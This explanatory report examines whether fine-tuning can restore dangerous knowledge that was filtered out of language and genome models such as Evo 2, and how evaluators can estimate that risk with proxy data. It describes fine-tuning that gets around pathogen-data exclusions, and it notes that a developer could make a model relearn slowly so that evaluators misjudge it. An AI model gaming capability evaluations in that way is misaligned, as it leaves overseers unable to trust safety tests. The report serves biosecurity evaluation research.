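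The figures also affect how much scarce data would hinder an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect good fine-tuning data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power, and note that creating WMDP's datasets and questions reportedly cost more than $200,000. Genuinely hazardous data should be even harder to assemble. That is a serious barrier if an attacker needs thousands of papers, but a much smaller one if a book's worth of text is enough. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether obtaining the data is a meaningful bottleneck.

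Filters also miss some documents, and larger models learn more from each of these. Shilov and colleagues worry that even a small amount of mislabelled text could give a capable model the dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that small increases in labelling error made filtering much less effective. Discarding more text can compensate, but it somewhat reduces general ability. They warn that the benefit of filtering could shrink again in sufficiently large models, which might learn from the few documents the filter misses or from a few examples in a prompt.

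To strengthen the filter, Glarou and Jaggi trained the model at regular intervals during pretraining to predict some of the removed documents worse. Compared with filtering alone, this tripled the number of tokens needed for recovery in the smallest model and increased it twentyfold in the largest, to 2.1 million. This result is the best evidence so far that resistance in language models can grow with size, though 2.1 million tokens is still a small dataset.

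Rosati and colleagues question whether missing information explains much of the slow relearning. They rewrote the released models' parameters in a mathematically equivalent form, so that each model gave the same answers as before but responded differently to training. The strong-filter model then learned its training questions about as well as the original model did, scoring 69.3% against the original model's 68.9%. A different rewriting made the original model learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own.

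The held-out questions support a weaker conclusion. On these, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0%, up from 45.3% but still below the original model's 60.0%. The change closed more than half the gap, and with only three runs of each model, the remaining gap could reflect chance or knowledge that the filtered model lacked. The comparison also favours the filtered model, because it had a helpful rewriting and the original did not. These runs were far shorter than the 10,000 steps in O'Brien's experiment.

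Even so, the result is a problem for evaluators who use learning speed to tell hidden knowledge from missing knowledge, as the measure from Donoway and colleagues is meant to do. A developer could make a model learn slowly without removing any knowledge from it. An evaluator who saw little improvement from a short run on proxy data might then conclude that the knowledge was absent, when a different method would have revealed it.

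## A genome model trained on related viruses

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on papers about the missing subject and on unrelated encyclopedia articles. Most proxy data falls somewhere between the two, and there is no agreed way to measure how far a set of laboratory questions is from weapons research. With genetic data, distance can be measured by how closely viruses are related. Two studies from late 2025 retrained Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, on viruses at different evolutionary distances from those in the test. Evo 2's developers had left the most worrying viruses out of its original training data.

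### What Evo 2 predicts

Evo 2 works much like a language model but is trained on DNA instead of text. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, developed it with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, a February 2025 preprint by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes training it on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic sequence. At each position, the model estimates how probable each of the four DNA letters is, given the letters before it. The training data has no labels for what genes do, but the model still learns a good deal of biology because evolution tends to weed out damaging changes. A mutation to which the model assigns a very low probability is therefore often harmful.

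Perplexity, which Harada and colleagues applied to ordinary text, is in effect the number of letters the model is still choosing between. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1, and guessing evenly among four letters gives 4. A logarithm turns it into bits of uncertainty:

$$\text{bits per letter} = \log_2(\text{perplexity})$$

Guessing therefore gives a loss of 2 bits per letter, and a 20% fall in perplexity lowers the loss by about 0.32 bits per letter, whatever the starting perplexity. Viral genomes are hard to predict. In *ViroBench*, a benchmark of genetic models on viruses, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that even the best scores were around 1.9 bits per letter.

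Evo 2's training data excludes all viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi. Its developers wanted to release the model openly without spreading the ability to design viruses that cause disease in people. They kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. Arc Institute's launch announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), describes the excluded group more simply as pathogens of humans and other complex organisms.

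The exclusion worked on the model as released. Brixi and colleagues report high perplexity on the excluded viruses and no correlation between the model's estimates and how well mutated viral proteins functioned. When testers tried to get the model to generate proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random. Brixi and colleagues also warn that later training for a specific task might get round the exclusion.

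### Relatedness as a measure of distance

Biologists group viruses into species, related species into genera, and related genera into families. Among animals, lions and tigers are two species in one genus, while the house cat belongs to the same family but a different genus. An evaluator can leave one group of viruses out of training, choose how closely related the training viruses are to it, and measure how much the training improves the model's predictions for the missing group.

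Taxonomic rank is a firmer scale than a ranking by topic. BLUR relied on its own judgment that films were closer to famous people than car brands were, whereas biologists had classified the viruses for other reasons. The ranks are still uneven, since two genera in one family may differ much more than two genera in another. Related viruses also tend to be similar in both form (their sequences) and subject (their biology), so an experiment of this kind cannot show which similarity helped.

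A crude calculation suggests how quickly the benefit could fall. Suppose that a model knows one virus by heart and has to predict a relative that has the same letter at a share $f$ of positions. It gives the known virus's letter a probability of $f$ and divides the rest equally among the other three. Its perplexity on the relative is then

$$\exp\left(-f \ln f - (1-f)\ln\frac{1-f}{3}\right)$$

If the two match at 90% of positions, the perplexity is about 1.5. At 70% it is 2.6, and at 50% it is 3.5, not far below the 4 of random guessing. Real models also learn general patterns that do not depend on matching letters, so they should do somewhat better than this copying model with distant relatives.

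### Holding out a species or a genus

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* as part of BioRiskEval, a set of tests for the dangerous abilities of biological models. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect people, holding out either one species of a genus or one genus of a family. For comparison, they measured its perplexity on harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pretraining.

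| Group held out | Training data | Perplexity on the held-out group |
|---|---|---|
| One species (two cases) | Other species in the same genus | Fell to the level of the harmless DNA in both cases |
| One genus, first family | Other genera in the family | Fell by about 20%, but stayed above that level |
| One genus, second family | Other genera in the family | No significant fall |

The species result did not surprise Wei and colleagues, since species within a genus usually have similar genomes. But it means that leaving one species out of a training set gives little protection when the genomes of related species are easy to obtain.

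This experiment is unusually clear evidence that the gain from training shrinks as the training data gets further from the test, because the model and the measure stay the same and the distance comes from an outside classification. In the second family, the genus held out in one test includes the species held out in another, which allows an especially close comparison. Those viruses became easy to predict when the training data included their nearest relatives, but the genus as a whole stayed hard to predict when all of it was held out. Too little training probably doesn't explain this, since the genus test in that family used more data and ran for longer.

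Two families are too few to draw a curve, though, especially when one shows a moderate gain and the other shows none. An evaluator who knew only that some proxy data came from "the same family" could not tell which result to expect.

The study also has no run in which the model trained on other members of the held-out group, so it gives no gain ratio. Perplexity on harmless DNA is an imperfect substitute for that run, because some kinds of sequence are easier to predict than others. The model may still be able to improve on a virus after its perplexity falls to the level for harmless DNA, or it may be close to its limit while its perplexity is still above that level.

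### Bacteriophages as harmless proxy data

All the viruses Wei and colleagues used for this training infect people. The experiment therefore matches the situation of an attacker who has data on nearly everything except the virus in question, and is less informative about an evaluator who has only harmless data.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, made the missing comparison. They fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on bacteriophages and another on harmful human viruses, then tested both on 12 human viruses that neither had seen. Two members of the team, Tina Hernandez-Boussard and Jaspreet Pannu, had also worked on Evo 2 itself. The median perplexities were:

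| Version of Evo 2 | Human viruses used to train the third version | Unseen human viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

On the unseen viruses, bacteriophage data lowered perplexity by 0.10 and human-virus data by 0.28, a gain ratio of about 0.36. This ratio is very uncertain. The difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant, so the harmless data may have done nearly as well as the hazardous data.

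The fine-tuning may also have taught the model nothing about human viruses. To save computing power, the team had shortened the stretch of DNA the model could process at once, and Black and colleagues suspect this slightly damaged the model. Any further training might repair that damage. If this repair accounts for the whole 0.10, the gain ratio for knowledge of human viruses is zero.

Even with the hazardous data, most of what the model learned was evidently specific to the genomes it trained on. Perplexity fell by 1.68 on those viruses, six times as much as on unseen ones. An evaluator who tested only on the training viruses would have greatly overestimated the gain on unseen ones.

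In another test, the models had to pick out mutations with a particular effect in a virus absent from all their training data. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen mutation with the effect above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The original model and the bacteriophage version did no better than guessing, while the human-virus version scored 0.59. An evaluator with only bacteriophage data would have concluded that fine-tuning could not bring out this ability. But the ability was slight, and an existing tool built for the task scored 0.8.

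The two studies suggest that a harmless virus can be too distantly related to hazardous viruses to be good proxy data. Bacteriophages were also already in Evo 2's pretraining data, so training on more of them may have added little. A harmless group absent from that data would better test the value of proxy data. Plant and animal viruses might have provided such a group, since Evo 2's makers excluded them along with human viruses, but neither study trained on them separately.

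### Predicting a sequence is not designing a virus

Low perplexity means that a model predicts existing genomes well, but the evidence that such a model can also produce the new, working sequences a designer needs is poor. Ye and colleagues had models complete viral genes from their opening letters and compared the predicted shapes of the resulting proteins with those of the natural ones. Only 22 of 1,143 pairs had broadly the same fold, and the best matches were mostly short proteins or proteins from bacteriophages. Some models with acceptable perplexity also produced sequences whose short patterns of letters differed markedly from those in real genes.

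*From prompts to genomes*, a paper on AI-driven sequence design, points out that a whole viral genome must also fit inside the virus's shell and suit its host, and that a plausible sequence guarantees neither. The developers of Evo 2 have made working bacteriophages with a version of the model fine-tuned on close relatives of the intended design. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a post marking the study's publication in *Nature* in March 2026, 16 of the 285 designs they tested in the laboratory worked. So a model trained on near relatives can sometimes produce a functioning virus, at least for a very small genome.

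Black and colleagues think perplexity could also mislead in the other direction. Someone with harmful aims may tolerate many failures, so a model that usually performs badly but occasionally produces something new and workable could be more worrying than one that only imitates known viruses well.

BioRiskEval provides some direct evidence that perplexity does not always track hazardous knowledge. After Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on one type of virus, its perplexity fell sharply. But when they used the model's internal signals to predict how severe different strains would be, the predictions improved by only about 5%. Perplexity may therefore be a poor measure of how much the model has learned about severity.

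Evo 2 may have had some knowledge of viruses before fine-tuning, because those internal signals already predicted the effects of mutations about as well as a protein model whose makers had not filtered out viruses. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between Evo 2's ordinary output and laboratory measurements from 0.03 to 0.16, roughly the level the internal signals had already reached, so some of the gain may have come from this latent knowledge. Ye and colleagues discuss a different model that classified viruses well without having trained on any, and suggest that it may have learned from the remnants of old viral infections in other organisms' genomes. Evo 2 also trained on such genomes.

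How recently a virus was discovered can also matter, not just how closely it is related to the training viruses. In *ViroBench*, the largest version of Evo 2 scored about 81 out of 100 at identifying what kind of organism a virus infects when the test viruses came from unfamiliar genera, but about 46 when they had been discovered more recently than the training viruses. The two test sets differ in other ways, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but an evaluator who checked only evolutionary distance could miss such a large drop.

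### What the tests say about filtering

Wei and colleagues conclude that filtering is not tamper-resistant in some circumstances and should not be a developer's only defence. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary for general readers, Wei, Siegel and Henderson still call filtering a useful first step and add that Evo 2's predictions are too weak and unreliable to be easily weaponised today. The team tested only Evo 2, and their data on severity covered only one type of virus.

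Black and colleagues similarly concluded that exclusion "raises the bar for misuse" but that fine-tuning can circumvent it. They want tests that can rule out harm, which would need to be sensitive enough that a dangerous model rarely passes. Neither perplexity alone nor training on bacteriophages alone seems sensitive enough.

The model's makers have not disputed these findings in their main statements. In a 2026 post, Arc Institute repeated that the exclusions weakened the model's performance on human viruses and that its attempts at pathogenic viral proteins were effectively random. Arc said that later, more capable models will need further safety work, but did not discuss the fine-tuning studies. Its claims concern the model before anyone retrains it, so they are compatible with the studies' findings.

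Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou and colleagues (2026) later tested a technical defence in *Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking*. They altered an earlier Evo model to make it resist fine-tuning. The change stopped simple attempts to fine-tune the model but not a better-informed one.

*The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governance, argues that evaluators should account for what a model could gain from additional biological data, including private or state-held collections that outsiders cannot examine. For virus genomes, evaluators can measure part of that gain directly because many of the sequences are public. Wei's and Black's teams could therefore train on the hazardous group itself instead of estimating the gain from a harmless one.

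## Transfer between ordinary scientific and technical fields

In a harmless field, researchers can run the full comparison by training one copy of a model on field A and another on field B, then testing both on B. This gives a real gain ratio, with A as the proxy data and B as the target data. Most published experiments of this kind were run for another purpose, usually to build better models, and seldom report the ratio, but several include the three scores needed to calculate it.

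### Relevant and irrelevant text

In *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues tested whether a model already trained on a broad mix of text would benefit from more training on text from one field. They trained separate copies of RoBERTa, an early language model, on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews. They then fine-tuned each copy on labelled examples of a classification task in the same field, such as deciding why one paper cites another. To check whether any gain came simply from more training, they repeated each task with a copy trained on text from an irrelevant field.

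| Task (field) | Irrelevant text | Score without extra text | After irrelevant text | After the field's own text | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of citations (computer science) | News | 63.0 | 66.4 | 75.4 | 0.27 |
| Relations between terms (computer science) | News | 77.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 0.54 |
| Relations between chemicals and proteins (biomedicine) | Reviews | 81.9 | 79.4 | 84.2 | −1.09 |
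| Roles of sentences in abstracts (biomedicine) | Reviews | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.6 | −0.75 |
| Partisan articles (news) | Computer science | 86.6 | 76.4 | 88.2 | −6.38 |
| Topics of articles (news) | Computer science | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 | Undefined |
| Helpfulness (reviews) | Biomedicine | 65.1 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 0 |
| Opinion of a film (reviews) | Biomedicine | 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.4 | −2.25 |

In the citation row, computer science papers raised the score by 12.4 points and news raised it by 3.4, so

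$$G = \frac{66.4 - 63.0}{75.4 - 63.0} = \frac{3.4}{12.4} \approx 0.27$$

News therefore gave about a quarter of the gain. But each score is an average of five runs, and the runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points without extra text and 4.1 after news. The standard error of the 3.4-point gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{5.8^2}{5} + \frac{4.1^2}{5}} \approx 3.2$$

The gain from news is barely larger than its error, so the true ratio could easily be zero. The gain from computer science papers, which has a standard error of about 2.8, is much more certain.

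The ratio of −6.38 for partisan articles is so far below zero mainly because its denominator is tiny. RoBERTa's original training data already included plenty of news, and further training on news added only 1.6 points, well within the variation between runs. The ten-point loss after training on computer science papers is a more useful measure.

Irrelevant text lowered the score on five tasks, left it unchanged on one and raised it on two. All the copies also had labelled examples from the target task, which an evaluator with only proxy data would lack. The ratios therefore apply to proxy data supplemented with a little target data.

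Fields are also rather coarse categories. Gururangan and colleagues took two biomedical tasks and trained a model on the text of one before fine-tuning it on the other. On the chemical and protein task, the model scored 80.4, lower than with no extra text, whereas training first on the task's own text gave 82.6. An evaluator who knew only that both texts were biomedical would have expected a gain.

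### Why transfer can be one-way

The same study measured how badly each copy predicted hidden words in unseen documents from all four fields. Lower numbers are better:

| Extra training | Biomedicine | Computer science | News | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.63 | 1.08 | 2.10 |
| Biomedicine | 0.99 | 1.63 | 1.69 | 2.59 |
| Computer science | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.92 | 2.78 |
| News | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
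| Reviews | 2.23 | 2.44 | 2.27 | 1.93 |

A table like this should be read down the columns. Comparing across a row means little, because reviews are harder to predict than papers for nearly every copy. In the computer science column, biomedical training changed nothing, so its gain ratio is 0. In the biomedicine column, computer science training did harm, and its ratio is −0.33. (The formula works for errors as well as scores, since the numerator and denominator both change sign.)

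In the toy model from Donoway and colleagues, the gain ratio equals the share of the target field that the proxy data covers. Transfer can then be much stronger in one direction. If fields A and B are sets of equally useful skills, and training on a field teaches all of them, then

$$G_{A \to B} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}, \qquad G_{B \to A} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

where $|A \cap B|$ is the number of skills the two fields share. If physics has 100 skills, astrophysics has 20 and they share 15, training on physics gives 75% of the benefit of training on astrophysics. In the other direction, the figure is only 15%. Most similarity measures, such as the share of vocabulary two fields have in common, give the same value both ways and so cannot predict this difference. Broad proxy data for a narrow target is the favourable direction, as long as the narrow field has few skills of its own.

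In *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, Yıldız, Punia and colleagues (2024) measured transfer across a much longer sequence of fields. They trained GPT-2 models, which are small and old by current standards, on 159 fields from M2D2, a collection of academic papers and Wikipedia pages. They trained the models on one field at a time and tested them on fields they had not reached yet. Performance on astrophysics improved most just after the models had trained on physics, as the overlap model would predict.

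The order of the fields made a large difference. When each field resembled the one before it, a model trained on only a few fields predicted later ones worse than the original model did. In random order, the smallest model steadily improved on unseen academic fields but never on unseen Wikipedia fields. Academic papers made up about five-sixths of the text, so the model may have learned more about how papers are written than about what they contain. The team also shuffled the order only once.

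Their results also show that training on similar fields first added very little when the model was then trained on the target field. The largest model's perplexity averaged 17.36 before training and 12.43 after training directly on each field. It averaged 12.28 when the model was first trained on a chain of similar fields, and 13.89 when the chain was random.

These figures measure how well a model predicts text, which does not always match how well it performs a task. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025), which also used M2D2, calls perplexity an often misleading measure of what a model knows. In Gururangan's results, for example, training on news made computer science papers harder to predict, yet scores on both computer science tasks rose slightly.

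### Mathematics gains from other fields but logic does not

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with reinforcement learning. Their Guru dataset covers mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and questions about tables. They trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 on 3,000 examples from one field at a time, then tested each resulting model on all six fields.

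Mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training data came from another field, while logic, simulation and tables improved meaningfully only with their own data. The pattern was much the same at both model sizes. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reasoning practice could bring out those abilities. They suggest it included far fewer logic puzzles, so the model had to learn to solve them. They did not vary the pretraining, so this remains a hypothesis.

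Transfer also varied with difficulty within a field. Training on other fields readily raised scores on easy mathematics and programming tests, but raised scores on hard ones much less. An evaluator who measured transfer on an easy proxy test could therefore overestimate transfer to a harder target.

The team presents the results for each test as a coloured grid, which is easy to misread because each column is scaled from its worst run to its best. A warm colour means only that one kind of training did better than the others, and the gain could be one point or twenty.

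Actual scores are available for the final models, which the team trained on all of Guru and compared with models that other groups had trained from the same starting point. One of these, the 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero, had practised mainly mathematics. It scored 55.7% on graduate-level science questions, against 50.6% for the Guru model, which had practised science itself. On zebra puzzles, where the solver combines clues to work out who lives in which house, it scored 0.5% against 45.2%. Even if Qwen scored zero on these puzzles before training, mathematics gave at most about 1% of the gain from the Guru data. The two models differ in their amount of training as well, but that could hardly explain a gap of this size. (Guru includes zebra puzzles, so its data was about as close to the test as target data can be.)

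Repeated attempts give another way to distinguish revealing a skill from teaching it. If training only makes a model use a stored skill more reliably, the untrained model should catch up when given enough tries. On competition mathematics, the smaller untrained model caught up after 64 attempts, but the larger one did not. On zebra puzzles, both Guru models solved problems that their untrained versions still could not. The results also changed with the settings used to generate answers, so Cheng and colleagues advise caution about this test.

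Training on all six fields together worked about as well as training on the target field alone, or better. *Speaking the Language of Science* (2026) reports a similar result for four scientific tasks, where joint training beat separate training on every measure. Because both mixtures contained the target data, these results are evidence that other fields can be added to it without hurting performance, but not that they can replace it.

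### Why transfer can be negative

The overlap model cannot produce a ratio below zero, because it assumes that training only adds skills. In practice, a language model's abilities all depend on the same parameters, and changes that help with one kind of text can make it worse at another. RoBERTa, for example, became worse at predicting papers and news articles after training on Amazon reviews, which are much shorter.

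The difficulty of the proxy data can also cause harm. Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model on two versions of their mathematics data, one complete and one containing mainly hard problems:

| Test | All problems | Mainly hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, hardest competition | 15.8% | 21.7% |
| Programming, easy | 82.3% | 73.1% |
| Programming, hard | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| Tables, simpler | 56.5% | 53.5% |
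| Tables, harder | 32.0% | 35.5% |

Training on harder problems improved the model's mathematics but lowered its score on easy programming by nine points. The subject of the training data was the same in both cases, so a gain ratio for "mathematics to programming" would depend on which problems the evaluator chose.

Even training a model on text from the target field can fail to improve its performance there. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models, all built by other teams, with the general models they were based on. When the prompt included three worked examples, the medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and tied in the rest.

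Many earlier studies had found that medical training helped. Jeong and colleagues attribute much of the gap between those findings and their own to method. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, since a prompt that suits the medical model may handicap the general one, and they checked whether each difference could be due to chance. When they dropped these precautions, medical training looked more useful than it was. Their explanation for the poor results is that recent general models may already have most of the medical knowledge the tests cover.

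These results make a gain ratio hard to use, because the denominator was zero or negative in most of these comparisons. The denominator also depends on who did the training, since $S_{\text{target}}$ is the score that one team reached with one method, and a better team might have scored higher with the same medical texts. A weak training run on target data makes the denominator too small, so the proxy data look like a better substitute than they are.

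For a safety test, negative transfer has a simple remedy. An attacker who finds that some training makes the model worse can go back to the original, so the evaluator should report

$$\max(S_0, S_{\text{proxy}})$$

as the estimate of what the model can do. If an evaluator reports only the fine-tuned score, training that damaged the model will make it look safer.

### Supervised and reinforcement training

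Evaluators who have chosen a proxy field must also choose how to train on it. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions in two ways. In supervised training, the model imitated full solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

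| Test | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Questions within a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The two versions performed similarly in mathematics, science and planning but very differently in programming, conversation and following instructions. An evaluator testing programming would have reported that mathematics is either harmful or good proxy data, depending only on the training method.

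Huan and colleagues trace this to how much each method changes the model. Supervised training teaches it to copy the wording of its training examples, including habits unrelated to correctness, while reinforcement learning mostly strengthens things the model already does. They compared the models' word choices before and after training, in response to a request for a resignation email. Reinforcement learning had shifted 14 words or word fragments and supervised training 158, many of them terms such as "wait" and "alternatively" that belong in a mathematics solution. The comparison is imperfect because the supervised version also received the larger model's reasoning, which the reinforcement version did not.

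They also found the same pattern in more than 20 existing models, using a transferability index that divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. The index measures how far a gain spreads, but it involves no training on target data, so it cannot show how well mathematics would replace that data. It can also be badly misleading. One supervised version scored 741.5%, apparently the best transfer in the experiment. The denominator was small because its mathematics had improved by only 18% in relative terms, and the numerator came almost entirely from the planning test, where a low starting score of 10.7 made the relative gain large. Without that test, the index would be about −25%. All the trained versions made a similar jump in planning, perhaps because the original model was not giving answers in a form the test could mark.

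Reinforcement learning does not guarantee good transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) tracked a model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. After 100 steps, its accuracy had risen by 1.74 points in mathematics and fallen by 0.31 in other fields, and the gap widened as training went on. Cheng's model, which lost nine points on easy programming, was also trained with reinforcement learning. The method seems to do less damage than imitation on average, but an evaluator should test saved copies from several stages of training.

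The training method also affects how much a model improves in the field it is trained on. In *BioAlchemy*, Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on biology questions drawn from research papers. Its average over five biology tests rose from 33.7% to 36.2% with supervised training and to 40.4% with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on another set of biology questions, whose mix of topics was less like that of current research, brought the average to 39.2%.

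If the set drawn from papers is the target data and the other set is the proxy, the gain ratio under reinforcement learning is 5.5/6.7, or 0.82. But if an evaluator compared reinforcement learning on the proxy with supervised training on the target, the same data would give a ratio of about 2.2. Both runs need the same method for the ratio to mean anything. The topics themselves may have mattered little. The margins of error of the two reinforcement scores overlap, and in the supervised runs a set of textbook questions, the least like current research, did as well as the questions from papers. (The textbook set had the advantage of solutions from a stronger model.)

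The gains also varied widely between tests, which the average does not show. Reinforcement learning raised the score on questions about genetic sequences from 8.4% to 18.7%, but added only three percentage points on ProtocolQA, the test of laboratory protocols on which gpt-oss had remained below the experts' score.

One advantage of supervised training is that it can supply facts. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) found that this training added medical knowledge to a model but lowered a measure of reasoning from 0.39 to 0.22. Reinforcement learning raised that measure to 0.42 and improved the accuracy of the medical facts in the model's answers by 12.4 points on the study's scale. A reward carries almost no medical information, so the model was probably making better use of facts it had already stored. Reinforcement learning is therefore a good starting point for an evaluator who wants to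 bring out a model's knowledge with proxy data, but some form of training on text is needed to teach the model what is in documents it has never read.

### Related properties of materials

In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) fine-tuned 25 models on four related tasks in materials science and tested each fine-tuned version on all four. In two of the tasks, the models had to give a number, either the band gap, which determines how readily a material conducts electricity, or the dielectric constant, which describes its response to an electric field. In the other two, they had to answer in words, giving either the type of crystal or a missing fact about a material.

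The strongest transfer was between the two numerical tasks. Llama-3-70B had an average error of 14 on the dielectric constant before training, 10 after training on band gaps and 2.1 after training on dielectric constants. The gain ratio is 4/11.9, or about 0.34. For GPT-4.1, band-gap training cut the error from 16 to 7.9. Its error after training on dielectric constants was not among the three lowest, so it was at least 2.1. The gain ratio must therefore be about 0.58 or more. The same proxy data can evidently help two models to very different degrees.

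In the other direction, training on dielectric constants lowered GPT-4o's band-gap error from 1.5 to 1.4, while training on band gaps lowered it to 0.80. The ratio of the two improvements is about 0.14, but because the figures are rounded, it could be anywhere from zero to nearly 0.3. These results don't establish that transfer is one-way, because the band-gap dataset was eight times larger and the published examples for the two directions come from different models.

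Training on numerical tasks barely improved results on tasks with answers in words. Models trained on band gaps correctly identified 13% to 35% of crystal types, no better than the 13% to 39% before training, while the best model trained on crystals reached 66%. All four tasks concern materials, so transfer seems to depend on the kind of answer as well as the subject.

Some of the numerical transfer may have little to do with knowledge of materials. Band gaps in the dataset run from 0 to 8, and dielectric constants run from about 1.5 to 100, with most of them low. A model that had only learned to give small numbers would make fewer large errors on dielectric constants, and the error measure gives large errors heavy weight. Training a copy of the model on shuffled band gaps would show how much of the gain comes from learning to give small numbers.

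A later study, *Verified experience improves materials prediction with large language models* (2026), gave a model stored experience from earlier prediction tasks instead of fine-tuning it. Experience with a related property led to smaller errors than experience with an unrelated one on all four numerical properties. On three of them, it also led to smaller errors than experience with the property itself. In the clearest case, the errors were 0.33 with related experience, 0.47 with unrelated experience and 0.50 with experience with the property itself. The related property in that case was the same band gap calculated by another method, which is much closer to the target than most proxy data could be.

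### Carrying the results over to hazardous fields

The findings most likely to carry over to hazardous fields are about the model rather than the subject. If Cheng and colleagues are right that training on other fields improves performance in a field that is common in the model's pretraining data, the same should hold for hazardous fields. Much of what a weapons researcher needs to know is ordinary biology, chemistry or programming. A general model's pretraining data includes a lot of this material, so training on harmless tasks should help the model use it. The documents that OpenAI filtered out of gpt-oss's pretraining data are more like the logic puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, so training on other fields would probably help less with the knowledge they contain.

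Damage from training should also carry over to dangerous subjects, since it does not depend on whether the subject is dangerous. Supervised training on harmless solutions could lower a model's hacking score, just as imitating mathematics solutions lowered a model's programming score in Huan's study.

The sizes of the ratios transfer much less well. The cleanest comparison of relevant and irrelevant text used a model from 2019, and newer models, such as Jeong's medical models, gain less from public text because they have already been trained on so much of it. No general model has been trained on secret research, so secret data could still add a great deal. If it does, a ratio measured in a public field would be too high, because its denominator leaves out the new information that makes secret data valuable.

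Researchers could get closer to the hazardous case by using papers published after a model's pretraining ended. These papers cannot be in the pretraining data, and anyone may use them. Researchers would train one copy of the model on older papers from neighbouring fields and another on the new papers, then test both on findings that appear only in the new papers. Training on the neighbouring papers would probably help less here than it did in most of the experiments above. The test would still not measure practical knowledge that nobody has written down.

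Nearly all of the reinforcement learning results come from a narrow range of tasks where a program can check the answer in seconds, such as arithmetic or coding. The only reliable way to check a laboratory procedure may be to carry it out. Neither an evaluator nor an attacker can do that thousands of times during training, so both would have to reward answers to written questions instead. The model could then get good at answering those questions without getting much better at the procedure.

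## Scaling laws that convert one kind of data into another

A gain ratio holds only for the amounts of data in the training runs used to calculate it. An evaluator may have plenty of harmless text and want to know what an attacker could do with a small collection of hazardous text, or with one ten times larger. Scaling laws, which are equations fitted to many training runs, might help. They predict how a model's loss falls as its data, size or computing power grows. Loss is the model's average prediction error per token (the logarithm of perplexity). A few of these laws cover training on one kind of data and testing on another, so an evaluator can use them to express the value of one kind as an amount of the other.

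### Effective data transferred

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much English text helps a model learn Python. They compared a model trained on Python from scratch with one of the same size that was pretrained on English and then fine-tuned on a small amount of Python. The pretrained model had a lower loss on unseen code. They call the extra Python that the scratch model would need to reach that loss the effective data transferred.

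After repeating the comparison across many model and dataset sizes, they fitted this law:

$$D_T = k \cdot D_F^{\alpha} \cdot N^{\beta}$$

- $D_T$ is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- $D_F$ is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, also in characters.
- $N$ is the number of parameters in the model, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position.
- $k$ is a constant that sets the overall level.
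- $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are exponents that set how fast $D_T$ grows with fine-tuning data and with model size.

For English to Python, the fitted values were $k = 19{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$. Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python. The law gives these results:

| Case | $D_T$ (characters) | $D_T$ divided by $D_F$ |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters, 40 million parameters | 142 million | 475 |
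| Ten times the Python | 215 million | 72 |
| A hundred times the Python | 326 million | 11 |
| Ten times the parameters | 342 million | 1,138 |

Ten times the Python raises the effective data transferred by only half, because $10^{0.18}$ is about 1.5. Ten times the parameters multiplies it by 2.4. (The law is approximate. For the 40-million-parameter case, Hernandez and colleagues read a multiplier of about 1,000 off their graph, roughly double what the equation gives.)

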